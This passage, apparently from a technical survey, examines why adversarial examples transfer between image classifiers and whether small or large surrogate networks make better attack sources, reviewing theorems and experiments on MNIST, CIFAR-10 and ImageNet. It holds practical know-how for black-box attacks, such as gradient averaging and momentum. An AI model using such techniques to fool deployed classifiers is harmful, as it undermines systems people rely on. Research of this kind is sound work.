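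V is an imperfect warning sign. It can't detect bias: if the one-feature surrogate learns the same weight from every training sample, V is zero, but the alignment never rises above 0.6. V can also miss variance, because it measures the loss's value, not its slope. At an input where all the stray features are zero, every noisy surrogate has the same loss, so V is zero even though each has an alignment of only 0.38. Adding a random constant to the loss would also increase V without changing any gradient.

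Demontis and colleagues favour less complex surrogates partly because they have lower loss variance. But they chose high- and low-complexity models with similar test accuracy, and their paired neural networks had the same layers and differed only in the penalty on their weights. Their results are therefore evidence for regularising a surrogate that already fits the task, but don't show that removing neurons would help.

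Transfer might change with a surrogate's size because bias and variance do. The smallest surrogates would have high bias, as in the one-feature example. Work on double descent suggests that variance is highest in networks barely large enough to fit their training data. If so, surrogates of about that size would have the noisiest gradients, and much larger ones might do better. This is a conjecture, because the double-descent experiments measured errors in predicted labels, and a network's gradients can be unstable even when its predicted labels are stable.

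### When accurate models must share adversarial examples

A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) comes closest to a formal version of the claim that inaccuracy harms transfer. It assumes that the images come from a generator, a function that turns random numbers into images. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share q of these images, and no class is too common, then the share of images with a perturbation of a given size that fools both is at least

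1 − (a term that shrinks as the permitted perturbation grows) − 2q

The share q is at most the sum of the two networks' test errors. In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, that sum is 28.9% for LeNet and the DenseNet, and 13.4% for ResNet-20 and the DenseNet. If CIFAR-10 met the theorem's conditions, the 2q term would subtract up to 57.8 percentage points from the guarantee for LeNet, and up to 26.8 for ResNet-20.

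However, a weaker guarantee does not imply failure, because the true share of vulnerable images could be the same in both cases. The theorem also proves only that shared perturbations exist, and an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient may find a perturbation that works only on the surrogate.

Tramèr and colleagues study a perturbation that moves each image a fixed distance in the direction from its own class's average image to the other class's. Computing it requires only these two averages, not a surrogate. They consider two-class classifiers of the form f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features and w gives each feature a weight. In a linear model the features are the pixels themselves. In a quadratic model they include products of pairs of pixels, and in a neural network they are the outputs of the second-to-last layer.

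Their theorem has two conditions. The weights w must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, with a cosine Δ much larger than the classifier's error rate. And the features must respond to the shift in pixels by moving mostly along that same difference. In symbols, if D is half the difference between the class averages in feature space and D⊥ is a perpendicular vector of the same length, then

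φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · D + β · D⊥

and the theorem requires

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · average of |β|

where r is the perturbation and y is +1 or −1 according to the class. When −yα is 1, the shift carries an average image of one class to the midpoint between the classes, and the β term allows for sideways movement that might cancel the effect. If both conditions hold, the classifier misclassifies perturbed images with non-zero probability.

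That is a weak conclusion, and the multiplier (1 − Δ)/Δ looks too small. The proof limits the perpendicular component of w to 1 − Δ, but by Pythagoras it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). Using this larger limit raises the multiplier from 0.82 to 1.52 at Δ = 0.55. This makes the condition harder to meet for all but a linear model, whose features never move in a perpendicular direction.

The measured effect was large anyway. When models had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a shift of length 4 cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. The accuracy of a convolutional network, the only model that Tramèr and colleagues found to fail the condition on its features, fell from 99.9% to 76%. They also found that linear and quadratic models whose weights did not line up with the class averages had low accuracy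 on this task. Accurate models therefore do share a weakness here, and a surrogate as simple as a linear model is enough to find it.

They then altered the data so that this stopped being true. On the original 3s and 7s, both kinds of model had over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. In the altered images, two centre pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, so it still used the shape of the digit. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but neither model's perturbations fooled the other, and the two perturbations had to be combined to fool both.

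The linear surrogate in this case has too little capacity to represent what the quadratic target relies on, and this does not show in its test error. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset has this property. They also describe a milder case, in which two models each use a different half of the input features. Adversarial examples made on one would not transfer to the other, but those made on a model that uses all the features should transfer to both.

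In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove that adversarial directions for two-layer networks transfer to linear classifiers, but that the reverse need not hold. This result also favours the richer surrogate, and they suggest that perturbations from more complex models are more likely to transfer. Demontis and colleagues recommend less complex surrogates, but the two positions are compatible. A linear model has more bias because it lacks features that a two-layer network can have, whereas Demontis and colleagues compare versions of the same kind of model at similar accuracy, which are more likely to differ in variance.

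### Shared predictive features

Most of these results don't explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similarity to the networks learning the same subtle but useful patterns in the data.

Their definitions cover two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training favours features only for their usefulness, so a network will use non-robust features whenever they help.

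Another invented example shows what this could mean for surrogates. Feature A averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Neither is rescaled, so distances match those in the input. Both features separate the classes equally well, but B is far more fragile because a change of 0.2 moves it from one class average to the other, while A needs a change of 4. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the best classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives 2 for A and 40 for B.

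Suppose the target uses both features. A surrogate that has learned only B has an alignment of 0.999 with the target, and one that has learned only A has an alignment of 0.05. Both surrogates have a test error of 2.3%. If a small network can learn only some of the features, its value to an attacker therefore depends heavily on which ones it learns.

To show that non-robust features are predictive, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard classifier assigned them to another class, then relabelled them with that class. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, test accuracy was 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random. It was 43.7% when they changed all images of a given class to the same other class, even though the visible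 content was then consistently paired with the wrong label. Training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained information that helps to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer. They made a relabelled training set using a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Shared features would produce this pattern, and it is good evidence that some targets share more features with a ResNet-50 than others do. But the experiment covered only five target architectures and always used the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so it didn't test whether a smaller surrogate would share fewer features with its targets.

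Not all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer. A network trained on these did not learn to classify well. So a surrogate's weaknesses can include both real patterns that other networks use and quirks of its own. The noisy surrogate in the earlier example has both, and most of the perturbation exploits its quirks.

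The shared-features account makes the original explanation more precise. Poor generalisation harms transfer when it results from the surrogate missing fragile features that the target uses, or relying on patterns that don't recur outside its training data. Test error reflects how much the missed features matter for classification, but an attacker needs the features that a small perturbation can reverse.

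### A bound based on weight norms

*On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wang and Farnia, 2023) is the most direct theoretical treatment of generalisation and transfer. Its theorem is about how well an attack generalises, not how well the surrogate classifies new images.

They treat an attack as a rule that assigns a perturbation to every image, and score it by the average loss it causes on whichever network in a large class of possible targets resists it best. They calculate this score once on the n training images and once for the whole population of images. The difference is the attack's generalisation error:

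attack's generalisation error = score on training images − score on new images

If it is small, the attack works nearly as well on new images as on the ones used to train the surrogate.

The attack maximises the surrogate's loss minus a penalty, (λ/2)‖δ‖², whereas the usual attack sets a fixed limit on the perturbation δ. Wang and Farnia show that if the surrogate's gradient changes by no more than λ per unit of distance, each image has exactly one best perturbation. Each such surrogate therefore defines a single attack, which makes the analysis possible.

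With probability at least 1 − ω, the attack's generalisation error is at most a constant multiple of

c · √(log(1/ω)/n) + (B + L_w/λ) · (R_V + L_w·R_w/τ²) · log(n) · log(D) / n

Here c is the largest possible loss, B limits the overall size of the training data, and D is the largest dimension of any weight matrix. L_w limits how steeply the surrogate's output can change. It is the product, over all layers, of the spectral norm of the weights (the most that a layer's weights can stretch a vector) and the steepest slope of that layer's activation function. R_w and R_V measure the complexity of the surrogate and of the class of targets, and are also built from weight norms. τ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far λ exceeds the minimum that the proof requires.

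The assumptions exclude many practical attacks. The surrogate's activation functions must be smooth, so the surrogate cannot use the widely used ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, although the target can. The penalty λ must also be large, which forces the perturbations to be small. In the proof, a perturbation can be no longer than L_w/λ. For a surrogate with five weight matrices of spectral norm 1 and activation slopes of at most 1, the conditions keep every perturbation shorter than 1/5. If the spectral norms are 2, the limit falls to 1/62. By comparison, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74.

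Even where the assumptions hold, a small difference between training and test performance does not guarantee high transfer, because the bound has no term for how much damage the attack does. An attack that never changes any image generalises perfectly, since it has no effect on the target's loss on either training or test images. Shrinking all the surrogate's weights towards zero reduces its contribution to the bound, but also shrinks the perturbations towards zero.

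The bound also leaves out the surrogate's test error. Its weight norms appear in standard bounds on a network's ordinary generalisation gap too, and this is the theoretical link between generalisation and transfer. The link is a reason to limit the norms of a surrogate's weights, and Wang and Farnia report higher transfer rates when they do so. But it is no reason to expect a small gap to help by itself. If a small gap did, networks too small to fit their training data would be among the best surrogates, because their gaps are small.

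The theorem also doesn't rank networks by parameter count. The dimension D enters directly only through its logarithm, so making every layer ten times wider adds just 2.3 to the logarithm. Width can also affect the norms inside R_w, by an amount that depends on the trained weights. A wide network with small norms can have a smaller bound than a narrow one with large norms. Wang and Farnia acknowledge that their method covers every network within the norm limits at once, so it can't capture how training picks one of them. They suggest extending the analysis to over-parameterised networks.

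## Experiments with surrogates of different sizes

In direct comparisons, small surrogates have done both much worse and much better than large ones. The failures mostly involve inaccurate networks. Among accurate networks, smaller or shallower surrogates often match or beat larger ones, although the ranking can change with the attack and the target.

### Six small models on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues trained six models on MNIST. For each model, they searched for the smallest perturbations that would make it misclassify every training image, then tested the other five on the perturbed images. Three of the models were linear classifiers with 7,840 weights each, which differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one (about 89,000 weights) and 200 in the other (about 199,000). The sixth was a linear classifier on top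 of 400 features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

The table gives transfer rates to the two networks with two hidden layers. Both classified every training image correctly before the attack, so the rates include no earlier errors. Perturbation size is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Surrogate | Test error | Perturbation size | Rate on 100-unit network | Rate on 200-unit network |
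|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.1 | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 48.1% | 47% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | – | 6.6% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 20.3% | – |
| Autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 | 9.4% | 6.6% |

The worst classifier has the highest transfer rates, but its perturbations are also more than twice as large as those from the lightly penalised one. Its heavy penalty makes it harder to fool, so the search needed larger perturbations. The team's experiment with enlarged perturbations showed that their size greatly affects transfer.

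Three of the surrogates had perturbations of nearly equal size, between 0.058 and 0.065. Among these, the linear classifier did worst and the 200-unit network best, as we would expect if the explanation under test were correct. This evidence is weak, though, because there was only one network of each kind and the perturbations stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary. The autoencoder model also doesn't fit the pattern. It had more weights and larger perturbations than the 200-unit network, but its adversarial examples fooled the 100-unit network less than half as often.

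### LeNet against more accurate networks

LeNet on CIFAR-10 is the clearest case of a small surrogate failing. When Wu and colleagues used the one-step attack with an ε of 10, perturbations made on LeNet fooled ResNet-20 and the DenseNet less than half as often as perturbations made on either of those two networks fooled the other.

In the experiment's other pair of networks, ResNet-20 and a DenseNet, transfer was about equal in both directions, at 71.6% and 72.0%, although DenseNets for CIFAR-10 usually have several times as many parameters as ResNet-20. This does not fit the idea that attacks are generally less effective when a small network is used to attack a large one.

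LeNet was also a poor target, with error rates under attack barely above its ordinary 23.1%. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they first removed misclassified CIFAR-10 images, but their results with a stronger attack suggest they did not. Increasing the attack from one step to five raised transfer between ResNet-20 and the DenseNet by 14 to 21 points but slightly lowered both rates against LeNet, as one would expect if most of LeNet's errors were there before the attack.

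*Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu and Zhu, 2020), the published version of the work, still lists LeNet among the trained networks but leaves out these transfer results, so the figures come only from the 2018 version.

### What gradient averaging reveals

Wu and colleagues also tested whether noise in the surrogate's gradient was to blame. They added random noise ξ to the image many times, computed the surrogate's gradient at each noisy copy, and took the average:

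G(x) = average of ∇ₓL(θ, x + ξ, y) over random ξ

The noise had a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Averaging the gradient over this noise gives the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which each point takes the average value of its neighbourhood. This cancels the parts of the gradient that reverse over short distances and keeps the parts that hold steady.

| Surrogate and target | One-step | One-step, averaged | Five-step | Five-step, averaged |
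|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet to ResNet-20 | 29.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| LeNet to DenseNet | 28.7% | 29.0% | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-20 to DenseNet | 71.6% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 97.6% |
| DenseNet to ResNet-20 | 72.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-20 to LeNet | 25.4% | 30.3% | 24.9% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet to LeNet | 26.0% | 31.9% | 25.9% | 28.4% |

Averaging helped the accurate surrogates a lot but barely helped LeNet. So even with local noise averaged out, LeNet's gradient must point in the wrong direction for the other networks. This suggests bias, meaning that LeNet cannot represent much of what the accurate networks have learned.

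The result does not prove that bias limits transfer, because the gradients were averaged over nearby inputs rather than over training runs. For a given label, the gradient of a two-class linear classifier points in the same direction at every input, so averaging over noisy copies would leave that direction unchanged even if the classifier had learned mostly chance patterns from its training sample. A better test would be to train several LeNets on different samples and average their gradients. The likely cause would be bias if transfer stayed near 29%, or variance if it rose sharply.

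On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues examined what the averaging removes by splitting the gradient of the surrogate, ResNet-34, into the averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it, then moving an image along each. A small move in either direction changed ResNet-34's classification. A small move along the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's, but even a large move along the remainder did not. The remainder is thus a weakness of the surrogate alone. The explanation under test attributes such weaknesses to small, poorly generalising networks, but ResNet-34 is a competent network with more than 20 million parameters.

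### Shallow and deep surrogates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Once the surrogate does the task reasonably well, making it deeper often seems to harm transfer. Wu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers of 500 units, and tested every pair using the one-step attack with an ε of 40 out of 255. They don't mention filtering the MNIST images.

| Hidden layers in surrogate | Weights | Transfer rates to the other three networks |
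|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 62.9% to 64.4% |
| 2 | 647,000 | 48.3% to 52.9% |
| 4 | 1,147,000 | 43.1% to 47.3% |
| 8 | 2,147,000 | 29.0% to 31.2% |

The network with no hidden layers has less than 0.4% of the weights of the deepest one, and its adversarial examples transfer twice as well. According to the 2018 version, all the MNIST networks classified 100% of training images and more than 98% of test images correctly. However, a network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier, and the best one that Szegedy and colleagues trained had a training error of 6.7% and a test error of 7.4%. A linear classifier is therefore very unlikely to come close to the claimed accuracy.

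Wu and Zhu repeat the table in the published version but drop the claim. They may have overlooked the linear model when they made it, or the network labelled 0 may have had a hidden layer. If that network was linear, adversarial examples from the least accurate surrogate transferred best, which is strong evidence against a simple link between test error and transfer. If it had a hidden layer, the table compares only accurate networks. In either case, transfer decreases from two to eight layers.

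The linear classifier's success also seems to contradict the first MNIST comparison, in which a lightly penalised linear classifier was a very weak surrogate, but the attacks were quite different. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate, whereas an ε of 40 lets every pixel change by 0.16 on the 0–1 scale, even if a smaller change would be enough.

The one-step attack also favours linear surrogates, because the gradient of an eight-layer network may change a lot over such a large step. Some of the decline with depth may therefore occur because the attack works poorly with deep surrogates. Running a many-step attack on the same four networks would show how much.

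For CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues compared ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers, again with the one-step attack. This comparison is more useful for judging the effect of size, because the three networks use the same building blocks and have similar accuracies (92.4%, 93.7% and 93.8%). ResNet-20, the smallest and least accurate, was the best surrogate against the DenseNet, reaching 71.6%, compared with 65.8% for ResNet-44 and 40.3% for ResNet-56. Wu and colleagues acknowledge one exception to the pattern of smaller surrogates doing better. When ResNet-20 was the target, ResNet-56 did slightly better than ResNet-44, at 66.2% against 65.4%.

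The 40.3% figure looks odd. ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy and 12 layers in depth, yet their rates against the DenseNet differ by more than 25 points. ResNet-56 also fooled ResNet-44 on 62.9% of images, so its perturbations were not weak in general. Chance differences between training runs could partly explain this. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings, but different random initial weights, had noticeably different transfer rates across 100 targets. A comparison with one network per depth can't separate this variation from an effect of depth.

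### Larger networks on ImageNet

Wu and colleagues concluded from their ImageNet tests that the best surrogates combine low test error with few parameters. In the published version, Wu and Zhu plot surrogates by these two properties for two targets, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, excluding surrogates from the target's own family. On images that all the networks had classified correctly, the success rates of a 20-step attack ranged from 19% to 54% against VGG-19 and from 8% to 51% against ResNet-152.

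The plot for ResNet-152 is weaker evidence than it looks. Four surrogates had rates between 45% and 51%, and the other six between 8% and 15%. Without the ResNets, the surrogates are DenseNets, VGGs, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, and the four successful ones were almost certainly the DenseNets, based on the results for individual pairs. DenseNets have few parameters and low test error, but they also resemble ResNets in design, because both use connections that skip layers. Any of these three properties could explain the gap.

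Comparing two networks from the same family removes much of this difficulty. ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters and a test error of about 30%, while ResNet-101 has about 45 million and an error of about 23%. Wu and colleagues used both as surrogates with an ε of 15, and again kept only images that all the networks classified correctly.

| Target | ResNet-18, one-step | ResNet-101, one-step | ResNet-18, five-step | ResNet-101, five-step |
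|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 51.8% | 38.9% | 58.0% | 41.6% |
| VGG-16 | 45.1% | 33.1% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.1% | 33.2% | 49.2% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 30.0% | 28.7% | 35.8% | 43.2% |

ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than ResNet-101 in seven of the eight comparisons, despite its higher test error. This seems inconsistent with the idea that test error determines how well a surrogate works. The exception was the five-step attack on DenseNet-161, where ResNet-101 was ahead by more than 7 points. The same experiment also compared two DenseNet surrogates, and the smaller one did better in five of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

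In another of the ImageNet experiments by Wu and colleagues, averaging gradients reduced the disadvantage of a deeper surrogate. Without averaging, ResNet-34 beat ResNet-152 by about 6 points against both VGG-13 and VGG-19. When both surrogates used averaged gradients, the lead shrank to 3.7 points against VGG-13 and 1.9 against VGG-19. Against DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 led by 1 point without averaging and 4.9 points with it. Part of the deeper network's disadvantage therefore seems to come from local roughness in its loss, which an attacker can reduce without changing the network's size or test error. Demontis and colleagues had this kind of roughness in mind when they recommended less complex surrogates.

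Liu and colleagues found no disadvantage in using deeper surrogates. They computed perturbations on ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers by running an optimiser for 100 steps. The transfer rates were 79%, 79% and 81% against VGG-16, and 82%, 88% and 89% against GoogLeNet. The deepest network did slightly better than the others against both targets, but with only 100 test images, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The perturbations were also large enough to fool most targets whichever surrogate was used, so any difference between the surrogates would be hard to detect.

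### The disagreement over VGG

VGG networks are plain stacks of layers from 2014 with very many parameters. In 2018 Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that perturbations computed on VGG networks transferred very well to other designs. Liu and colleagues had found a similar result with VGG-16, whose perturbations fooled the three ResNets on 78% to 83% of images and GoogLeNet on 95%. VGG-16 was even a slightly better surrogate for attacking ResNet-50 than either of the deeper ResNets.

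Wu and colleagues found the reverse. Only 10.8% of the adversarial examples they made on VGG-13 with five steps fooled ResNet-101, and 15.9% fooled DenseNet-121. Both groups used only images that every network in the test classified correctly, so filtering doesn't explain the difference.

The size of the perturbations explains some of the gap. The root-mean-square change per pixel in Liu and colleagues' work was about 23, on a scale of 0 to 255. Wu and colleagues allowed no pixel to change by more than 15, so their perturbations were smaller by at least a third. This would lower every surrogate's rate, but it doesn't explain why VGG did as well as ResNets in one study and far worse in the other, because each group used perturbations of about the same size for all its surrogates.

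The attack method matters too. Wu and colleagues ran several attacks on DenseNet-121 with the same step size and number of steps. In the table below, momentum means that each step keeps some of the direction of previous steps.

| Five-step attack on DenseNet-121 | From VGG-13 | From ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.9% | 49.2% |
| With momentum | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| With averaged gradients | 44.7% | 73.1% |
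| With both | 60.9% | 86.5% |

VGG-13 looks nearly useless with the plain attack and quite effective with averaging. Averaging did not help LeNet, so the two networks have different weaknesses. Some of what VGG-13 has learned carries over to DenseNet-121, but the plain attack makes poor use of it. The choice of attack doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because VGG-13 stays well behind ResNet-18 throughout.

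The remaining difference is between the networks themselves. Wu and colleagues used versions of VGG with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training to keep their mean and spread steady. Liu and colleagues used the VGG-16 that its designers released, which doesn't use batch normalisation. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) argue in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* that batch normalisation makes adversarial examples transfer less well. They report that it pushes a network towards non-robust features, which are useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

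That mechanism is a little surprising, because if networks share their non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, relying on them more should help transfer. It would harm transfer only if the additional features, or the way the network uses them, were particular to that design. Batch normalisation alone can't be enough to make a network a poor surrogate, because ResNets and DenseNets normally include it and were good surrogates in the same tests. It may do more harm in a plain stack of layers than in a network with skip connections. One could test this by attacking the same targets from one VGG design with and without batch normalisation, using the same attack and budget.

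If batch normalisation is the main cause, the case counts against the explanation based on test error. Benz and colleagues note that batch normalisation makes networks more accurate, and it adds very few parameters. A VGG surrogate with batch normalisation would then be almost the same size as one without it and have lower test error, but its adversarial examples would transfer less well.

### Later comparisons within the ResNet family

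It is still unclear from tests of more recent attacks whether shallow or deep ResNets make better surrogates. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 as surrogates for two attacks that compute gradients on altered copies of the image. Admix blends in a little of other images, and MaskBlock hides one block of the image at a time. The table gives success rates on the six targets other than these two ResNets. The last four targets are based wholly or partly on transformers, a newer type of image network. Any images that a target misclassified before the attack would affect both surrogates' success rates in much the same way.

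| Target | ResNet-18, Admix | ResNet-101, Admix | ResNet-18, MaskBlock | ResNet-101, MaskBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 74.6% | 77.5% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.4% | 77.4% | 79.6% | 61.9% |
| ViT-B | 31.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 19.5% |
| PiT-B | 42.6% | 49.7% | 25.3% | 29.8% |
| Visformer-S | 59.8% | 60.9% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Swin-T | 63.0% | 58.6% | 43.7% | 38.5% |
| Average | 61.1% | 60.0% | 42.7% | 40.5% |

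On average, ResNet-18 is 1 or 2 points ahead of ResNet-101, but only because of one target, DenseNet-121. Without that target, ResNet-101 is ahead by about 2 points with Admix and 1 point with MaskBlock. The result of a smaller study would therefore have depended on which targets it used.

Whether a smaller surrogate works better also depends on the attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), an attack called FRO worked better from ResNet-18 than from ResNet-101 on at least seven of 11 targets. One of these was ResNeXt-50, for which ResNet-101 was the better surrogate under both Admix and MaskBlock. The suggested reason is that transfer depends on more than the surrogate's capacity. Attacks of this type combine gradients from many altered copies of the input and gain little if the surrogate's early layers respond to all the copies in the same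 way.

A few other results also favour surrogates of modest size. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that ResNet-18 was the best of the surrogates it evaluated, though with an unusual training schedule. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested attacks on commercial image services and found that transfer neither rose nor fell steadily with the surrogate's depth and parameter count, and that a surrogate of well-chosen depth could outperform both simpler and deeper ones.

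The ResNet comparisons rule out a steady improvement in transfer as surrogates become larger and more accurate, but these results do not establish a general rule that smaller is better. ResNet-18 is also much larger than LeNet, with nearly 200 times as many parameters, and it classifies about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly among 1,000 classes.

### Size, accuracy and architecture change together

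A network's size can be measured by depth or by parameter count, and the two can rank networks differently. VGG-13 has 13 layers with adjustable weights and about 133 million parameters, ResNet-101 has 101 layers and 45 million, and DenseNet-121 has 121 layers and only 8 million. The weak transfer from VGG-13 to ResNet-101 is therefore from a small network to a large one by depth, but the reverse by parameter count. Wu and colleagues use parameter count in their main ImageNet comparison, then describe the result as a disadvantage of deeper models. For DenseNets, which are deep but have few parameters, the two measures lead to opposite predictions.

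Within a family, accuracy usually rises with size, so comparing two networks measures the combined effect of accuracy and size. ResNet-101 is 7 or 8 points more accurate than ResNet-18, but its five-step rate against VGG-13 was 16.4 points lower. If accuracy helps transfer and size harms it, the harm from size would have to be greater than 16.4 points, because it also offset the benefit of accuracy. By the same reasoning, the rise from 28.7% to 71.6% when ResNet-20 replaced LeNet would understate the benefit of accuracy, because ResNet-20 is larger.

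This argument works only if the networks differ in nothing but size, and in both cases they also differ in design. ResNet-18 is built from blocks of two layers and ResNet-101 from blocks of three, with a narrow layer in the middle. LeNet and ResNet-20 have even less in common. ResNet-20 has skip connections, like the target DenseNet, and LeNet has none, so similarity in design could explain some of the 43-point difference. The ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers share a design and have nearly equal accuracy, so they isolate depth better than the other comparisons. But because they are all accurate, comparing them doesn't show what happens when a surrogate is too small for the task.

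An experiment could test whether LeNet's design caused its failure by narrowing ResNet-20 until its accuracy fell to LeNet's 77%, then using it to attack the same DenseNet. A transfer rate near 70% would suggest that the design was the cause. If the rate were near 29%, the cause would more likely be low accuracy or low capacity, but the experiment couldn't show which, because narrowing the network changes both.

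## Experiments with targets of different sizes

Large networks may be harder to fool from any surrogate, which could partly explain a small surrogate's failure against a large target. There is little sign of this among image networks with standard training. Larger networks are more reliably robust after adversarial training, in which they learn from perturbed inputs, but much of their apparent advantage in transfer tests is just higher accuracy on ordinary images.

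### A narrow and a wide network on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues tested a ResNet and a version of it with layers ten times as wide, which gives most layers about 100 times as many weights. They trained each network in several ways. They then used one network to perturb CIFAR-10 test images, with an ε of 8, and measured how accurately another network with an independent random initialisation classified them.

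The table shows the pairs in which both networks had standard training or both were trained on PGD perturbations. The last column is an estimate of the rate after removing images that the target already misclassified.

| Training | Surrogate | Target | Target's accuracy before attack | After one-step attack | After seven-step PGD | Estimated transfer rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | Narrow | 92.7% | 32.9% | 6.6% | 92.9% |
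| Standard | Narrow | Wide | 95.2% | 34.9% | 10.9% | 88.6% |
| Standard | Wide | Narrow | 92.7% | 27.6% | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| Standard | Wide | Wide | 95.2% | 21.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Narrow | Narrow | 79.4% | 60.2% | 57.7% | 27.3% |
| Adversarial | Narrow | Wide | 87.3% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial | Wide | Narrow | 79.4% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial | Wide | Wide | 87.3% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 26.5% |

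With standard training, replacing the narrow target with the wide one lowers the narrow surrogate's success rate by about 4 points but raises the wide surrogate's by 1.5, so the wide target does not seem harder to fool in general. Changing the surrogate makes more difference. Against the wide target, the narrow surrogate succeeds 88.6% of the time and the wide one 100%, and the wide surrogate also does better against the narrow target.

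Here the larger, more accurate surrogate works better, unlike in most of the comparisons between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101. This supports the original explanation, although the narrow network still does well. It misclassifies only 7.3% of ordinary test images, and its perturbations fool the wide target most of the time. The experiment also varies width, whereas the ResNet comparisons mainly vary depth.

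Mądry and colleagues conclude that transfer falls as capacity rises. They base this partly on attacks between adversarially trained networks, which left the target with 64.2% accuracy when both networks were wide and 57.7% when both were narrow. But this comparison changes the surrogate and the target together, and the wide target was 7.9 points more accurate before the attack. The estimated transfer rates are almost the same, at 26.5% for the wide pair and 27.3% for the narrow pair.

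Their other reason is a fairer comparison, in which the surrogate stays the same and only the target gets wider. Their results contain 36 such comparisons, including those with networks trained on one-step perturbations, and the wide target had the higher accuracy under attack in 29. All seven exceptions involved a wide surrogate. In one of them the narrow target kept 26.8% accuracy and the wide target 0%, although Mądry and colleagues describe the exceptions as few and close. Many of the gains also reflect little more than the wide network's higher accuracy without any attack. For targets trained on PGD perturbations, that lead was 7.9 points, and eight of the 12 comparisons show a gain of between 8.1 and 8.7 points.

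The adversarially trained pairs suggest that a mismatch between the two networks affects transfer more than the size of either one. Transfer is about 27% between networks of equal width and 17% or 18% between networks of different widths, whether the wider or the narrower one is the target. LeNet was an extreme case, since adversarial examples made on accurate surrogates had almost no effect on it.

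On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of a convolutional network, then two copies of a version with twice as many filters. The target's accuracy on transferred examples rose slightly with size. They also report that the gradients of the surrogate and the target become less correlated as capacity grows. Because both networks grew together, neither result can be attributed to the target's size alone.

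### How small gradients can make a network look robust

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, widened a seven-layer convolutional network by adding filters. They attacked each version directly on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, counting only images it had classified correctly. Wider networks had smaller input gradients and were more robust to the one-step attack and PGD, but they were no more robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Sun and colleagues conclude that added capacity does not bring real robustness.

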